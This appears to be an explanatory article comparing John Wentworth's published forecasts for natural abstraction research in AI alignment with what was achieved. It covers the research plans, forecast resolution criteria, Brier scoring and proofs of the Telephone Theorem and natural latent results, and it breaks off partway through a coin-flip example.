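# Progress forecasts by natural abstraction researchers compared with what was achieved

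## What the researchers set out to do

A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that many different minds would arrive at, because it keeps only the information that is relevant far away. "Tree" and "temperature" are candidates. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what people want. Its main proponent is John Wentworth, an independent researcher who has been trying to turn it into a mathematical theory since 2021. David Lorell later joined him. Every December, Wentworth publishes a plan for this work, usually with a report on the past year and some estimate of future progress.

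The posts are public and dated, so anyone can compare them with what followed. Understanding the comparison requires knowing what the two researchers were looking for and what they hoped to build with it.

### A gas in a box

A full description of a gas takes six numbers per molecule, three for position and three for velocity, and a litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules. The molecules collide constantly, and every collision magnifies any error in an observer's knowledge of their velocities. If each collision made the error ten times larger, a measurement accurate to twenty decimal places would be useless after about twenty collisions, and a molecule of ordinary air goes through billions of collisions a second. Real observers always start with some error, so, as Wentworth explains in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), what they know about individual molecules soon stops helping them predict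 anything.

Three numbers replace the roughly 10²³ that described the gas: the total energy, the number of particles and the volume of the box. These stay constant because collisions pass energy between molecules without changing the total, the molecules cannot leave, and the walls do not move. The best prediction they allow is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the standard formula for the spread of velocities in a gas. The probability density of a velocity v is proportional to exp(−mv²/2kT), where m is the mass of a molecule, T the temperature and k a constant of nature. Energy and particle number together determine the temperature (in the simplest gas, E = ³⁄₂NkT), and the volume determines how thinly the molecules spread out.

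The argument applies to any observer, so a human, an alien and a superintelligent machine would all arrive at the same three quantities. Only an observer with perfect knowledge of the starting state, and enough computing power to follow every collision, could do better. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth quotes a colleague who describes this as the difference between superintelligence and omniscience.

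The general form is short. Let X be all the details of one part of the world, Y the state of some part far away, and f(X) a summary of X. Then f(X) is a good abstraction if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

which means that someone who knows the summary gains nothing about Y by learning the remaining details. "Far away" can refer to time, as with the gas, or to space. The jiggling of molecules inside a resistor makes no difference to a distant part of the circuit once an engineer knows how the resistor relates voltage to current. A water bottle contains something like 10²⁴ particles, and six numbers give its position and orientation.

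In the nineteenth century, physicists found the right summary of a gas. Wentworth wants a theory for finding such summaries of things nobody has a formula for, like trees or people.

### Three claims and an experiment for each

Wentworth set out the project in April 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He split the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims.

Abstractability is the claim that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. The proposed test was to run a detailed low-level simulation of a realistic system and measure whether a few numbers can carry all the information that reaches distant parts.

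Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. To test this, the researcher runs the same kind of simulation but checks whether the summaries correspond to anything a person would recognise.

Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, learn roughly the same summaries. To test this, the researcher would build a simulated environment whose abstractions are already known, train a predictor or an agent in it, and look for those abstractions inside the trained system.

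Wentworth regarded abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions. He expected to settle convergence partly by proving theorems about which systems learn which abstractions in which environments. He was not yet sure what those theorems should state, so he proposed to repeatedly train various systems, see what they learned, build a model that fit the results, and test the model on cases it did not yet cover.

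None of these experiments could begin immediately. Computing by brute force what information reaches a distant part of a simulation requires averaging over every possible value of all the noise in between, which is infeasible for any realistic simulation. The researchers therefore first had to find faster algorithms, and then a practical way to check whether a trained system had learned a particular abstraction.

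One of Wentworth's reasons for believing the hypothesis before any of this exists is that science works. The speed of a sled on a slope could in principle depend on billions of variables, but an experimenter who controls about a dozen gets the same speed every time. He gave another reason in May 2022 on AXRP, a podcast about alignment research, in the episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. A small child learns the word "apple" from one or two examples, while by his rough count a learner with no prior idea of what words tend to mean would need about 2 to the power of a million labelled pictures. The child must therefore start with strong expectations about what counts as a thing. That seems right, but those expectations might come from the structure of the world, which an AI would share with the child, or from the brain that all children share, which an AI would not have.

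A reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* similarly argued that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, in which case an AI with a different design would have little reason to form them. This objection applies to some of the concepts that alignment needs most, though not to the gas example. The hypothesis does allow minds to differ in some of their concepts, since people who have never encountered snow can do without a concept of it.

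*Natural Abstractions* (2023), an outside review of the research agenda, separates the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical description of those abstractions. The claim could be true even if describing the abstractions requires different mathematics.

### Finding a concept and aiming at it

People care about trees and other people, not the quantum fields that physics uses to describe them. An engineer who wants an AI to keep people safe has to specify "people" in a form the AI can use, and nobody knows how to do that. If the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, a capable AI will already have formed the concept, and the engineer will have to find it in the AI rather than define it.

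Wentworth described the resulting strategy in August 2022, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Interpretability is the study of a neural network's internals to work out what the network is computing. Given very good interpretability tools, he proposed three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept for whatever it ought to aim at, such as human values or the user's intentions.
2. Find the part of the AI that searches for ways to reach a goal.
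3. Rewire that search so that the chosen concept is its goal.

Wentworth calls this retargeting the search. It assumes that the AI has natural abstractions inside it and a general search process that accepts different goals. Its appeal is that the trainers would set the goal by hand, which removes the inner alignment problem, the danger that training leaves an AI with a goal its trainers didn't intend. They would still have to choose the right goal, and he did not think the scheme robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

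In the discussion under the post, a critic doubted that advanced AIs will contain such a search. The critic argued that searching is slower than using rules of thumb made for one task, so training should favour the rules of thumb. The critic added that if a system weighs up only ten plans, most of the work is in coming up with those ten, so a new goal at the end changes little. Wentworth replied that rules of thumb can also be general. In a maze, straight-line distance to the exit is a useful guide, and it remains useful if someone moves the exit. The disagreement was about how real networks are organised inside, which neither side could settle from first principles.

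He started with a slightly different strategy. In *The Plan* (December 2021), he wanted to resolve the basic confusions about agency (what it is for something to have goals and act on them) and then build an AI that learns human values and optimises for them. By *The Plan − 2022 Update*, he considered the best target for early systems an open question. Corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to accept correction, was now a contender, and the answer would depend on which targets an AI's internal concepts could express. His current strategy, set out in the 2023 post, is to understand agency and abstraction well enough to read an AI's concepts reliably, pick a target among them, and retarget the search.

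Wentworth's daily work changed little when his target changed. In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, from October 2022, he explained that he treats a plan as the most likely route and spends his effort on robust bottlenecks, which are subproblems that block many different routes. His example is an engineer in 1940 who wants to build a solid-state amplifier. Quick prototyping and good ways of seeing electric fields would help that engineer whichever design eventually worked. He thinks the robust bottleneck for alignment is understanding abstraction.

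### The abstraction thermometer

In 2021, Wentworth's end goal was to build an abstraction thermometer, an instrument that would take a simulation or a trained network and output its natural abstractions in a standard form that people can read. He called it the "holy grail" of the project. As a final test of the hypothesis, researchers would apply it to the real world and check whether they recognised the abstractions it produced.

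He compared its likely effect to the thermometer's effect on the study of heat. With such a tool, a researcher could measure whether a given network represents the concept of a tree or of human values.

Building the thermometer and confirming the hypothesis are separate achievements. A reliable thermometer might return quantities that no human recognises, which would count against human-compatibility. Its makers would first have to show that it works on systems where the answer is known. For a simulated gas, it should return energy, particle number and volume.

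Wentworth later called the tool a pragmascope. *The Plan − 2023 Version* describes how a researcher would use it to train a neural network on some environment, identify the internal structures that correspond to natural abstractions, and translate them into readable form. Identifying those structures would rely on a theorem, not yet proved, about how structures inside a trained system come to match structures in its environment.

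That theorem has two halves, and the 2025 post divides the work the same way. In the territory-first approach, researchers look for properties of physical systems that make certain summaries natural, as chaos does in the gas. In the mind-first approach, they train different networks on real-world data and look for regularities in how the networks store what they have learned. Most of the effort up to 2025 went into the territory-first approach, including the work on natural latents, the group's main mathematical tool.

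### Deconfusion, paradigms and the theory-practice gap

Much of the research is deconfusion, which aims to produce better questions and concepts rather than instruments or, as yet, answers. In *The Plan*, Wentworth describes being confused about a subject as not knowing which questions matter, which approximations work, what one can safely ignore or how to split the problem up. Engineers who launch satellites know these things about their work, but he thinks nobody knows them about agency. For example, biologists say the bacterium *E. coli* seeks sugar because it keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises and tumbles in a random direction when the concentration falls. But their equations for the cell contain nothing that corresponds to a goal, and there is no agreed way to find one in them.

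A paradigm is a shared set of questions, tools and standards that lets a field make steady progress. Wentworth considered alignment "preparadigmatic" in 2021, and he was optimistic early on largely because he expected it to develop a paradigm.

The theory-practice gap is the work between a theorem that seems right and a method that works on real systems. Wentworth expected most of the effort to go there, and he counts crossing the gap as part of understanding, because a theorist whose theory fails in practice is still confused. He also expected the difficulty to come early, as it did with solid-state devices, which followed much more easily once the first field-effect transistor worked. In *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) he wrote that crossing the gap ultimately means building a product and learning from its users how well the theory works.

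### The people and the yearly plans

Wentworth came to the subject from systems biology and financial markets, where people also talk about goals that are not in their models. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, funded the 2021 project, on which he planned to spend at least six months. The 2023 post names Lorell as his daily collaborator, and at the end of 2024 Wentworth still described the group as "just myself and one other person". The *Natural abstractions* entry in the Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, also lists Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat, and estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work in the area.

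The two researchers spend most of their time talking through test cases. For example, one simulation might represent a solid object as connected particles, while another represents it as a grid of cells that light up where the object is. The researchers ask how the mathematics would apply to each. When an idea looks workable, they program a toy version, which takes days, but deciding what to try next takes much longer.

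| Published | Document | Main matter |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* | The three claims, their experiments and the thermometer |
| December 2021 | *The Plan* | The first full strategy, with its reasoning |
| December 2022 | *The Plan − 2022 Update* | First progress report; a wider choice of targets |
| December 2023 | *The Plan − 2023 Version* | The strategy restated from the beginning |
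| December 2024 | *The Plan − 2024 Update* | Attempts to put the theory into practice |
| December 2025 | *The Plan − 2025 Update* | Open problems in the territory-first and mind-first work |

Wentworth wrote the 2023 post as a starting point for newcomers, and both later updates refer readers to it for the strategy. However, the earliest time estimates appear only in the 2021 and 2022 posts.

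## Turning the yearly plans into checkable forecasts

Wentworth wrote the plans to explain a strategy. He wrote most of them as answers to imagined questions, and his estimates appear within those answers. Some estimates have a number and a date, but many have neither. A reviewer of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* asked what would count as success or failure for the project. Anyone comparing the forecasts with the results has to answer that question for each forecast.

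### From a sentence to a forecast

The procedure has four steps:

1. Find every statement about the future and copy its exact words and date.
2. Write down the probability and the deadline, or note that there is none. "Next year" becomes a calendar date.
3. Classify the statement by how firmly the author stood behind it.
4. Write a resolution criterion, which is the observation that settles whether the forecast came true.

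Ideally, someone writes the criteria for judging a forecast before the results come in. The results of the oldest forecasts are already known, so anyone writing criteria for them now could easily choose ones that the results happen to meet or miss. The best protection is to use standards that Wentworth set at the time.

The statements fall into four classes. A commitment is a promise about the author's effort, such as the six months that Wentworth set aside in April 2021. He could keep that commitment without discovering anything. He described it that September, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update*, as a period of work "before stopping to re-evaluate". An expectation is what the author thinks will happen. A hope is what the author would like to happen, however likely it is. A conditional guess applies only if something else happens first.

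For example, the best-known short-term forecast comes from *The Plan* (2021). Wentworth wrote "expect/hope" of having efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions "demo-ready in the first half of next year", after which engineers would apply them to interpretability while he moved on. The deadline for the algorithms is therefore 30 June 2022. The engineers' work needs a separate entry because it has no date and depends on people who did not work for him. Since "expect/hope" fits two classes, the table records both.

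In his April 2021 post, he wrote that the algorithms could be imprecise and less than fully general, but that they had to work on "a reasonable variety of realistic systems". A fair criterion is a public demonstration, by the deadline, that recovers the known abstractions of several different simulated systems without brute-force calculation.

The first step uses the original wording because authors later recall their forecasts in weaker terms. In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, a year after the forecast, Wentworth recalled only that he "was hoping" to have the algorithms. He also wrote in 2021 that he expected a paradigm, but in December 2024, when he had largely given up on the field developing one soon, he called it a hope.

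Some predictions are too vague to use as checkable forecasts. For example, *The Plan − 2023 Version* predicts that readers who find their favourite approach on its list of bad ideas will eventually agree that the approach won't work. It gives no date, and nobody could survey those readers.

### The forecasts

The table lists the main forecasts from April 2021 to December 2024, without their outcomes. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

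| Made | Forecast | Class | Probability | Due | Resolution criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2021 | "At least the next six months" on testing the hypothesis | Commitment | None | Oct 2021 | Wentworth works mainly on the project until then |
| Dec 2021 | Efficient algorithms "demo-ready in the first half of next year" | Expectation and hope | None | 30 June 2022 | A public demonstration recovers known abstractions in several simulated systems |
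| Dec 2021 | Engineers "apply them to interpretability" | Expectation and hope | None | None | Someone else uses the algorithms on a trained network |
| Dec 2021 | Alignment becomes "basically-paradigmatic" in "~5 years" | Expectation | None | Dec 2026 | Independent groups share problems, tools and standards |
| Dec 2021 | "At the very least", Wentworth has "a workable paradigm" | Expectation | None | Dec 2026 | An outsider can follow his written method and get the same answers |
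| Dec 2021 | The Plan works "in time" | Expectation | Above 50% | Arrival of AGI | Developers use its methods to align the first AGI |
| Dec 2021 | AGI: "My median is maybe 10-15 years" | Expectation | 50% | Dec 2031 to Dec 2036 | AI improves itself without human help, across many kinds of work |
| Dec 2021, repeated Dec 2023 | A change of strategy once AGI is "18-24 months" away | Conditional commitment | None | None | Wentworth comes to believe AGI is that close and changes his work |
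| Dec 2021, published Dec 2022 | About 3 years for the "core conceptual pieces" | Expectation | None | Dec 2024 | No agreed test (discussed below) |
| Dec 2021, published Dec 2022 | About 8 years for the whole Plan, restated as 7 | Expectation | None | Dec 2029 | Researchers can reliably read an AI's concepts and make one of them its goal |
| Dec 2022 | The field converges on "decoding the internal language of neural nets" | Expectation | 40% | Dec 2023 to Dec 2024 | More than half of technical alignment researchers mainly do this |
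| Dec 2022 | Others take over "most of the training work" with new researchers | Hope | None | Dec 2023 | Someone else runs most of the training |
| Dec 2023 | Success with an image generator leads to "a simple product" | Conditional guess | "Probably" | None | If the experiments succeed, outside users get a product |
| Dec 2024 | A good outcome from AGI | Expectation | Below 50% | Arrival of AGI | Humanity survives AGI and keeps control of its future |
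| Dec 2024 | A "3-4x productivity multiplier" | Requirement | "Very plausible" | None | The two researchers report reaching it |
| Dec 2024 | AGI in "~10 years" if excitement about new models is overblown | Conditional guess | The likelier case | About Dec 2034 | As for AGI above |
| Dec 2024 | An AI winter "in the next year or so", in the same case | Conditional guess | "Likely" | About Dec 2025 | Investment in AI falls sharply |
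| Dec 2024 | "2-3 years to criticality" if the excitement is justified | Conditional guess | The less likely case | Dec 2026 to Dec 2027 | As for AGI above |

The 2023 plan contains very little that can be checked. Wentworth gave no date in it for finishing any of the research and no median date for AGI. He did repeat a probability of roughly 10% for "alignment by default", the possibility that ordinary training with human feedback works because networks learn human-like concepts. That estimate has no deadline and concerns a rival route to safety.

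The table has no row for December 2025 because *The Plan − 2025 Update* gives no probability or date for any of the open problems it describes. Wentworth wrote in it that he and Lorell did not yet know what their next major result would look like. A reader asked how his AGI timelines had changed and suggested that about five more years seemed plausible.

### What the odds refer to

"In time" means before AGI kills everyone, so the deadline for the 2021 odds is the arrival of AGI, whenever that is. In January 2023 the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy, in *The Plan (to align AI), with John Wentworth* (2023), advertised the forecast as a probability above 50% of aligning AI in 10 to 15 years. This combines the odds of success with the median date for AGI, which the original stated separately. Wentworth had come close to combining them himself a month earlier, when he wrote of his optimism about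 solving alignment in "the next 10-15 (well, now 9-14) years". If AGI arrived in 2028 with alignment unsolved, the Plan would have failed under the original wording, but the deadline in the podcast's version would still be years away.

The odds from 2021 and 2024 are also for different events. The 2021 figure is the chance that the Plan works, while the 2024 figure is the chance of a good outcome by any route, including alignment by default. If the Plan working would guarantee a good outcome, then a figure below 50% for a good outcome means the Plan's chance of working is also below 50%, and possibly much lower.

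Wentworth's 2021 median for AGI is hard to refute because half the probability lies before the date and half after it. Neither AGI in 2028 nor AGI in 2045 would prove the forecast wrong. He called it a gut estimate and said another AI winter (a collapse in funding and interest) wouldn't shock him. He also didn't define AGI. In 2024 he wrote of "criticality", the point at which an AI can improve itself autonomously and in more than narrow ways. The table uses this test for all the AGI forecasts to make them comparable, although a lower bar, such as doing most office jobs as well as people, could resolve the 2021 forecast earlier.

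The 2024 forecast put AGI two or three years away if models like OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, deserved the excitement about them, and about ten years away if they didn't. The only way to tell which case applies is to wait and see whether such models reach criticality, which is what was being forecast. A checker should therefore treat the two guesses as one forecast that criticality probably won't arrive by the end of 2027, and will then most likely arrive around 2034. The forecast also has a testable implication about the AI winter. If 2027 ends without criticality, a winter should have begun by about the end of 2025.

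Wentworth and Lorell estimated in 2024 that they would need to work three to four times as productively to feel "basically on track". Wentworth thought this plausible partly because, by his estimate, working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive. Nobody has independently measured either number. A reader of the 2025 update took this requirement to assume about ten years until AGI. If so, and if the amount of work stays fixed, they faced thirty to forty years of work at their 2024 pace. Wentworth didn't do this calculation, and his yearly plans haven't given a new total since December 2022, when he wrote that seven years remained.

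Checking Wentworth's 40% forecast requires deciding what three of its words mean. The "field" could include everyone who works on AI safety or only technical researchers. "Primarily" suggests more than half of them. "Converge" could mean reaching that share or merely moving towards it, and on the looser reading almost any growth in interpretability would count. The stricter reading is fairer, since he put the forecast below even odds and presumably didn't think mere growth was unlikely. A checker also shouldn't count all interpretability as decoding a network's internal language, since Wentworth complained in the same post that many interpretability researchers had not yet accepted that their main job was to match structures inside the network to structures in the world.

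### The eight-year estimate

In December 2022 Wentworth disclosed that a year earlier he had privately estimated the Plan would take about eight years. He had expected to spend three of them on "the core conceptual pieces of agent foundations", the mathematical study of what agents are and how they pursue goals. The other five were for crossing the gap between theory and practice.

He called this his inside view, an estimate based on the details of the project, which he made by extrapolating from how fast he felt it was going. The published odds came from an outside view, which is based on how similar projects have gone and so allows for the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take. The two views were compatible. Eight years from December 2021 is December 2029, which left a margin of two to seven years before his median dates for AGI.

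This estimate needs two dates in the record, when he says he made it and when other people could read it. The gap between them matters little for the total, because he publicly restated it as seven years in December 2022, which left the end date unchanged. The three years for concepts are harder to date, because he did not restate them as two and said that theory and practice would overlap, with theory "somewhat more front-loaded". The concepts would be due in December 2024 if all the theory came first, but if the two kinds of work alternated, the last concepts could arrive later without contradicting him. The table uses December 2024, but a result from 2025 would be a less serious miss than that date suggests.

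He disclosed the estimate in the same post where he judged progress to be in line with it, so readers could not compare the two themselves beforehand.

### How to judge a vague result

Wentworth has argued for making research forecasts checkable. In *How to make prediction markets useful for alignment work* (2022), he complained that nearly all the alignment-related effort on prediction markets went into forecasting when advanced AI would arrive, which rarely affects what a researcher does on a given day. He wanted questions about research, including what evidence would appear for or against the natural abstraction hypothesis. He suggested that researchers write questions such as how they will rank a topic's importance in three years, promise to answer them, and let others bet on the answers.

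One reader, tailcalled (2022), posted forecasting questions about several research programmes on Manifold, where people bet play money. The question about Wentworth's programme was whether tailcalled would judge, on 20 October 2026, that it had "achieved something important". At one point traders put the chance at 27%. "Something important" is vague, but the question has a fixed date and a named judge, who planned to consult researchers such as Wentworth unless the answer was obvious. When a trader asked what would happen if the researchers changed direction, tailcalled replied that finding a good new direction would also count, though an unrelated change might not.

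A similar Manifold question, *Will ARC's Heuristic Arguments research substantially advance AI alignment before 2027?*, covers the Alignment Research Center, whose researchers study "heuristic arguments", less rigorous relatives of mathematical proofs. The question resolves to no if the mathematics succeeds but people don't consider it directly applicable or central to alignment, which is a likely result in any theoretical programme. It also resolves to no if a method works on toy problems but can't find hidden triggers planted in Llama 2, a real language model. However, it can resolve to yes if the programme itself fails but work that came out of it leads to a substantial advance.

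Two of Wentworth's forecasts particularly need this kind of rule.

The first is about the "core conceptual pieces", but there is no agreed list of them. A checker could start from the questions that Wentworth said in 2021 nobody knew how to answer. They include whether *E. coli* has a goal, what kind of mathematical object human values are, how to tell whether one agent is trying to help another, and how to recover the goal that a trained network has learned. He also described what a good answer looks like, using the example of why evolved systems are modular, or built from fairly separate parts. It should resemble a proof covering a broad class of systems, and explain the necessary conditions well enough that someone can adapt the argument to other conditions. On this test, the forecast comes true if most of the questions have answers of that quality.

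The list is an imperfect test because Wentworth never tied the three years to it, and because good research can change the questions. A theory might show that asking for the goal of a bacterium is a mistake. That would be progress, but it would leave an item on the list unanswered. The alternative is to accept Wentworth's word that the pieces are in place. He knows best what he meant, but he also has a stake in the answer. The safest rule is to apply both tests and call the forecast met or missed only when they agree.

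The other difficult phrase is "workable paradigm". Wentworth predicted that the field would have a general roadmap and toolset in about five years. He added that he at least expected to have a paradigm himself, but was less certain "whether anyone else jumps on board". If a paradigm with one adherent counts, the forecast could hardly fail, because nearly any researcher with settled habits could claim to have one.

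The forecast of a "workable" paradigm can be tested if "workable" means that other people could use the paradigm, even if nobody does. Wentworth wrote in 2021 that researchers would soon be able to investigate questions like "does this model know what a tree is?" and get measured answers by a standard method. An outsider could therefore apply Wentworth's published instructions to a network Wentworth had not worked on and see whether they produce an answer that a second outsider can reproduce. This test doesn't depend on how popular the paradigm is, so it is consistent with his hedge.

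The forecast about the whole field requires more to count as met. In 2022 Wentworth noted that he and two other alignment theorists, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, had independently arrived at roughly the same problem, and he called such convergence a hallmark of a "proto-paradigm". Since agreement on the problem is only a first step, a full paradigm should also require separate groups to use the same tools and accept each other's results as answers. Wentworth restated the forecast that year without the fallback, so the field-wide version should carry more weight.

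### Scoring the probabilities

The usual way to score forecasts with probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each forecast, take the stated probability p, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average over all N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where oᵢ is 1 or 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

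Wentworth gave convergence a 40% chance. If the field converged, he scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 he would get by always saying 50%. If it didn't, he scores (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16, which is better. Neither result shows whether 40% was a sensible figure, since events with a 40% chance happen quite often. Even if 40% was exactly right, his average score over many such forecasts would be 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24, barely better than 0.25. It would take nearly 400 independent forecasts of this kind to distinguish that difference from luck (by two standard errors).

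The five yearly plans contain only one exact probability with a deadline. The "above 50%" chance that the Plan succeeds could mean 51% or 95%, which would give Brier scores of 0.26 and 0.90 if it fails. The AGI median doesn't help measure accuracy either, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens. Most of the checking therefore has to rely on promised results and their due dates.

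## Checking the theoretical results

In December 2021 Wentworth estimated that the core concepts would take about three years, which made them due in December 2024. The comparison starts from the two theorems he had published before making that estimate, and only later results count towards the forecast.

The theorems use two quantities from information theory, both measured in bits. The conditional entropy H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains after learning B. It is zero exactly when B determines A. The mutual information I(A;B) is how much learning A reduces uncertainty about B. The conditional mutual information I(A;B|C) is the same reduction for someone who already knows C, and it is zero exactly when A and B are independent given C.

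### The two theorems of 2021

In the game of Telephone, players whisper a message down a line, and it degrades along the way. Suppose the message is one random bit and each player mishears it 10% of the time. The first listener has 0.53 bits of information about the original, and the tenth has about 0.008. If nobody mishears it, the whole bit survives however long the line is. Wentworth's Telephone Theorem is that, in the long run, information is either perfectly conserved or lost.

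To prove it, divide a system into layers X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, so that X₀ can influence each layer only through the layer before it. The information I(X₀;Xₙ) can never rise as n grows, and it can't fall below zero, so it approaches a limit. The loss at each step is

I(X₀;Xₙ) − I(X₀;Xₙ₊₁) = I(X₀;Xₙ|Xₙ₊₁).

If the loss is zero, someone who knows Xₙ₊₁ learns nothing more about X₀ from Xₙ. The reverse is also true, because of how the layers are arranged. Therefore

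P(X₀|Xₙ) = P(X₀|Xₙ, Xₙ₊₁) = P(X₀|Xₙ₊₁).

The left side depends only on Xₙ and the right side only on Xₙ₊₁, so some quantity has exactly the same value in both layers. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint. For a gas in a sealed box, the layers are moments in time and energy is one such quantity.

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update*, Wentworth says he found that only deterministic constraints conserve information perfectly. He thought this was useless for systems with any randomness and dropped it for two and a half months. The theorem replaced an earlier attempt to approximate systems as linear, which had failed on chaotic ones. It was also easier to compute with, because finding a constraint means solving equations rather than averaging over every possible value of the noise.

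The other theorem extends a classical result by Koopman, Pitman and Darmois. Consider n flips of a coin that lands heads with probability θ. If k of them are heads, the probability of the sequence is

θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = exp[k log(θ/(1 − θ)) + n log(1 − θ)].

The single number k contains everything the flips can reveal about θ, however many there are. The classical theorem starts from such a summary and works back to the formula. Suppose many variables are independent given θ, and a summary G of fixed size keeps everything they reveal about θ. Under some technical conditions, their distribution must have the form

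P(x|θ) = h(x) exp[Σ λⱼ(θ)Gⱼ(x)] / Z(θ),

which statisticians call an exponential family. The normal and Poisson distributions are examples.

The classical version of the theorem assumes that all the variables have the same distribution, which isn't true of the parts of a chair or a tree. Wentworth spent a couple of months extending it to variables with different distributions, though his version allows a limited number of exceptions. He hoped to show that distant parts of the world always follow exponential families, with the deterministic constraints as their summaries. At the time he wasn't sure which parts of a physical system the theorem's variables should represent.

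### The maximum-entropy form

Combining the two theorems gave Wentworth a guess about the general form of all abstractions. Let x be the detailed state of a system, h its high-level description and h₀ some fixed reference value of that description. The guess was roughly

P(x|h) = P(x|h₀) exp[Σ λᵢ(h)fᵢ(x)] / Z(h),

where each fᵢ depends on only a small local part of x. Distant parts are independent in the reference distribution P(x|h₀), so the exponential term has to account for every long-range connection. This is a maximum-entropy form. Among all distributions that give the fᵢ particular averages, it stays closest to the reference and so adds no further assumptions.

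In 2021 Wentworth had rough arguments for the formula under extra assumptions, but no general proof. In May 2022 he published what he called his current best arguments for it. The formula never became a theorem, and the group's main 2025 paper does not use exponential families. This was the first theoretical work after his three-year estimate, and it did not produce a finished piece.

### Soares's objections

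Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research organisation, had independently arrived at the same hope for natural abstractions as Wentworth. He questioned Wentworth about the mathematics at length, and in 2023 he wrote that the technical ideas were "oversold and underwhelming whenever I look closely".

One of Soares's objections was that the mathematics covered only infinite systems. He wanted to understand concepts like "window", and there are only finitely many windows. He had examined a relative of the Telephone Theorem in which someone repeatedly picks a variable at random and redraws it given the values of all the others. Only information stored in many places survives this process. Wentworth had sketched a proof that, once the surviving information is known, any finite summary of the system reveals almost nothing more about variables far enough along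 an infinite list. Soares found an example in which the answer for the infinite system was not the limit of the answers for finite ones.

Soares also argued that the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem assumes that a small summary G exists, which is what most needs explaining. Having few underlying parameters does not guarantee a small summary. For example, the centre of the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is a single number, but keeping all the information a sample contains about it requires keeping every observation. Wentworth had been confusing small parameters with small summaries, and he agreed that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems".

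More broadly, Soares complained that Wentworth claimed more in his English descriptions than the theorems proved. Soares offered the charitable reading that Wentworth had meant the results only as suggestive, but Wentworth rejected that reading when he commented on a draft.

Wentworth conceded more to three outside reviewers who criticised the same work in March 2023. He agreed that results about infinite systems were not enough and had spent the previous couple of months on finite approximations. He also admitted that he had been "a bit overexcited" in one place and had assumed without proof that conserved information would fit into a small summary. But he defended the roughness of his proofs, saying that he didn't yet know the right mathematical setting and that making an argument rigorous in the wrong one would waste effort. One reviewer accepted this but replied that most of the work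 lay in turning the ideas into results about finite systems, whereas Wentworth's writing suggested that much of the theory was already done.

### What a natural latent is

At the end of 2023, in *Natural Latents: The Math*, Wentworth and Lorell introduced a framework that works for finite systems and tolerates approximation. A latent is a variable that someone uses to explain observations without observing it directly. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the observations. L is a natural latent over them if it meets two conditions:

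- Mediation: the observations are independent given L, so P(X₁, …, Xₙ|L) = P(X₁|L) × … × P(Xₙ|L).
- Redundancy: each observation alone determines L, so for every i there is a function fᵢ with L = fᵢ(Xᵢ).

For example, two strings of six random bits might share their first three bits and be otherwise unrelated. Those three bits are a natural latent because you can read them off either string (redundancy) and, once you know them, neither string gives any more information about the other (mediation). The first bit alone meets the redundancy condition but not mediation, since the strings share two more bits. The whole first string meets mediation, but its last three bits can't be read off the second string, so it fails redundancy.

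This is the deterministic definition, from *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, published in July 2024. The 2023 version, which defines what are called stochastic latents, allowed L to contain some randomness. Its redundancy condition was only that leaving out any one observation loses no information about L. With two observations, either one must give as much information about L as both together.

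### The central theorem

The main result concerns a variable L that meets the redundancy condition and a variable M that meets the mediation condition. In the simplest case there are two observations:

**If L is recoverable from X₁ and from X₂, and M makes X₁ and X₂ independent, then M determines L.**

*Proof.* Write L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But both of these are L, so L is independent of itself given M. For every value l,

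P(L = l|M) = P(L = l and L = l|M) = P(L = l|M)².

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares. Given M, each value of L is therefore either certain or impossible, so M determines L. ∎

Nothing in this proof requires an infinite system. Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, so the theory also needs a bound on the error:

**H(L|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(L|X₁) + H(L|X₂).**

*Proof.* Uncertainty about L splits into the part that X₁ removes and the part that remains:

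H(L|M) = I(L;X₁|M) + H(L|X₁,M) ≤ I(L;X₁|M) + H(L|X₁).

Adding X₂ to L can only increase the information shared with X₁, so

I(L;X₁|M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + I(L;X₁|X₂,M) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|M) + H(L|X₂).

Substituting the second line into the first gives the bound. ∎

The three terms on the right measure how far M falls short of mediation and L falls short of redundancy. If all three are small, M almost determines L. This result answered Soares's objection about infinite systems within the three years.

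Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, illustrate the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Carol considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times (X₁) and then another 1,000 times (X₂). Let M be the bias, and let L record whether heads or tails won the first batch, with a tie counting as heads. The three terms are:

- I(X₁;X₂|M) = 0, because the flips are independent for anyone who knows the bias.
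- H(L|X₁) = 0, because the first batch shows who won it.
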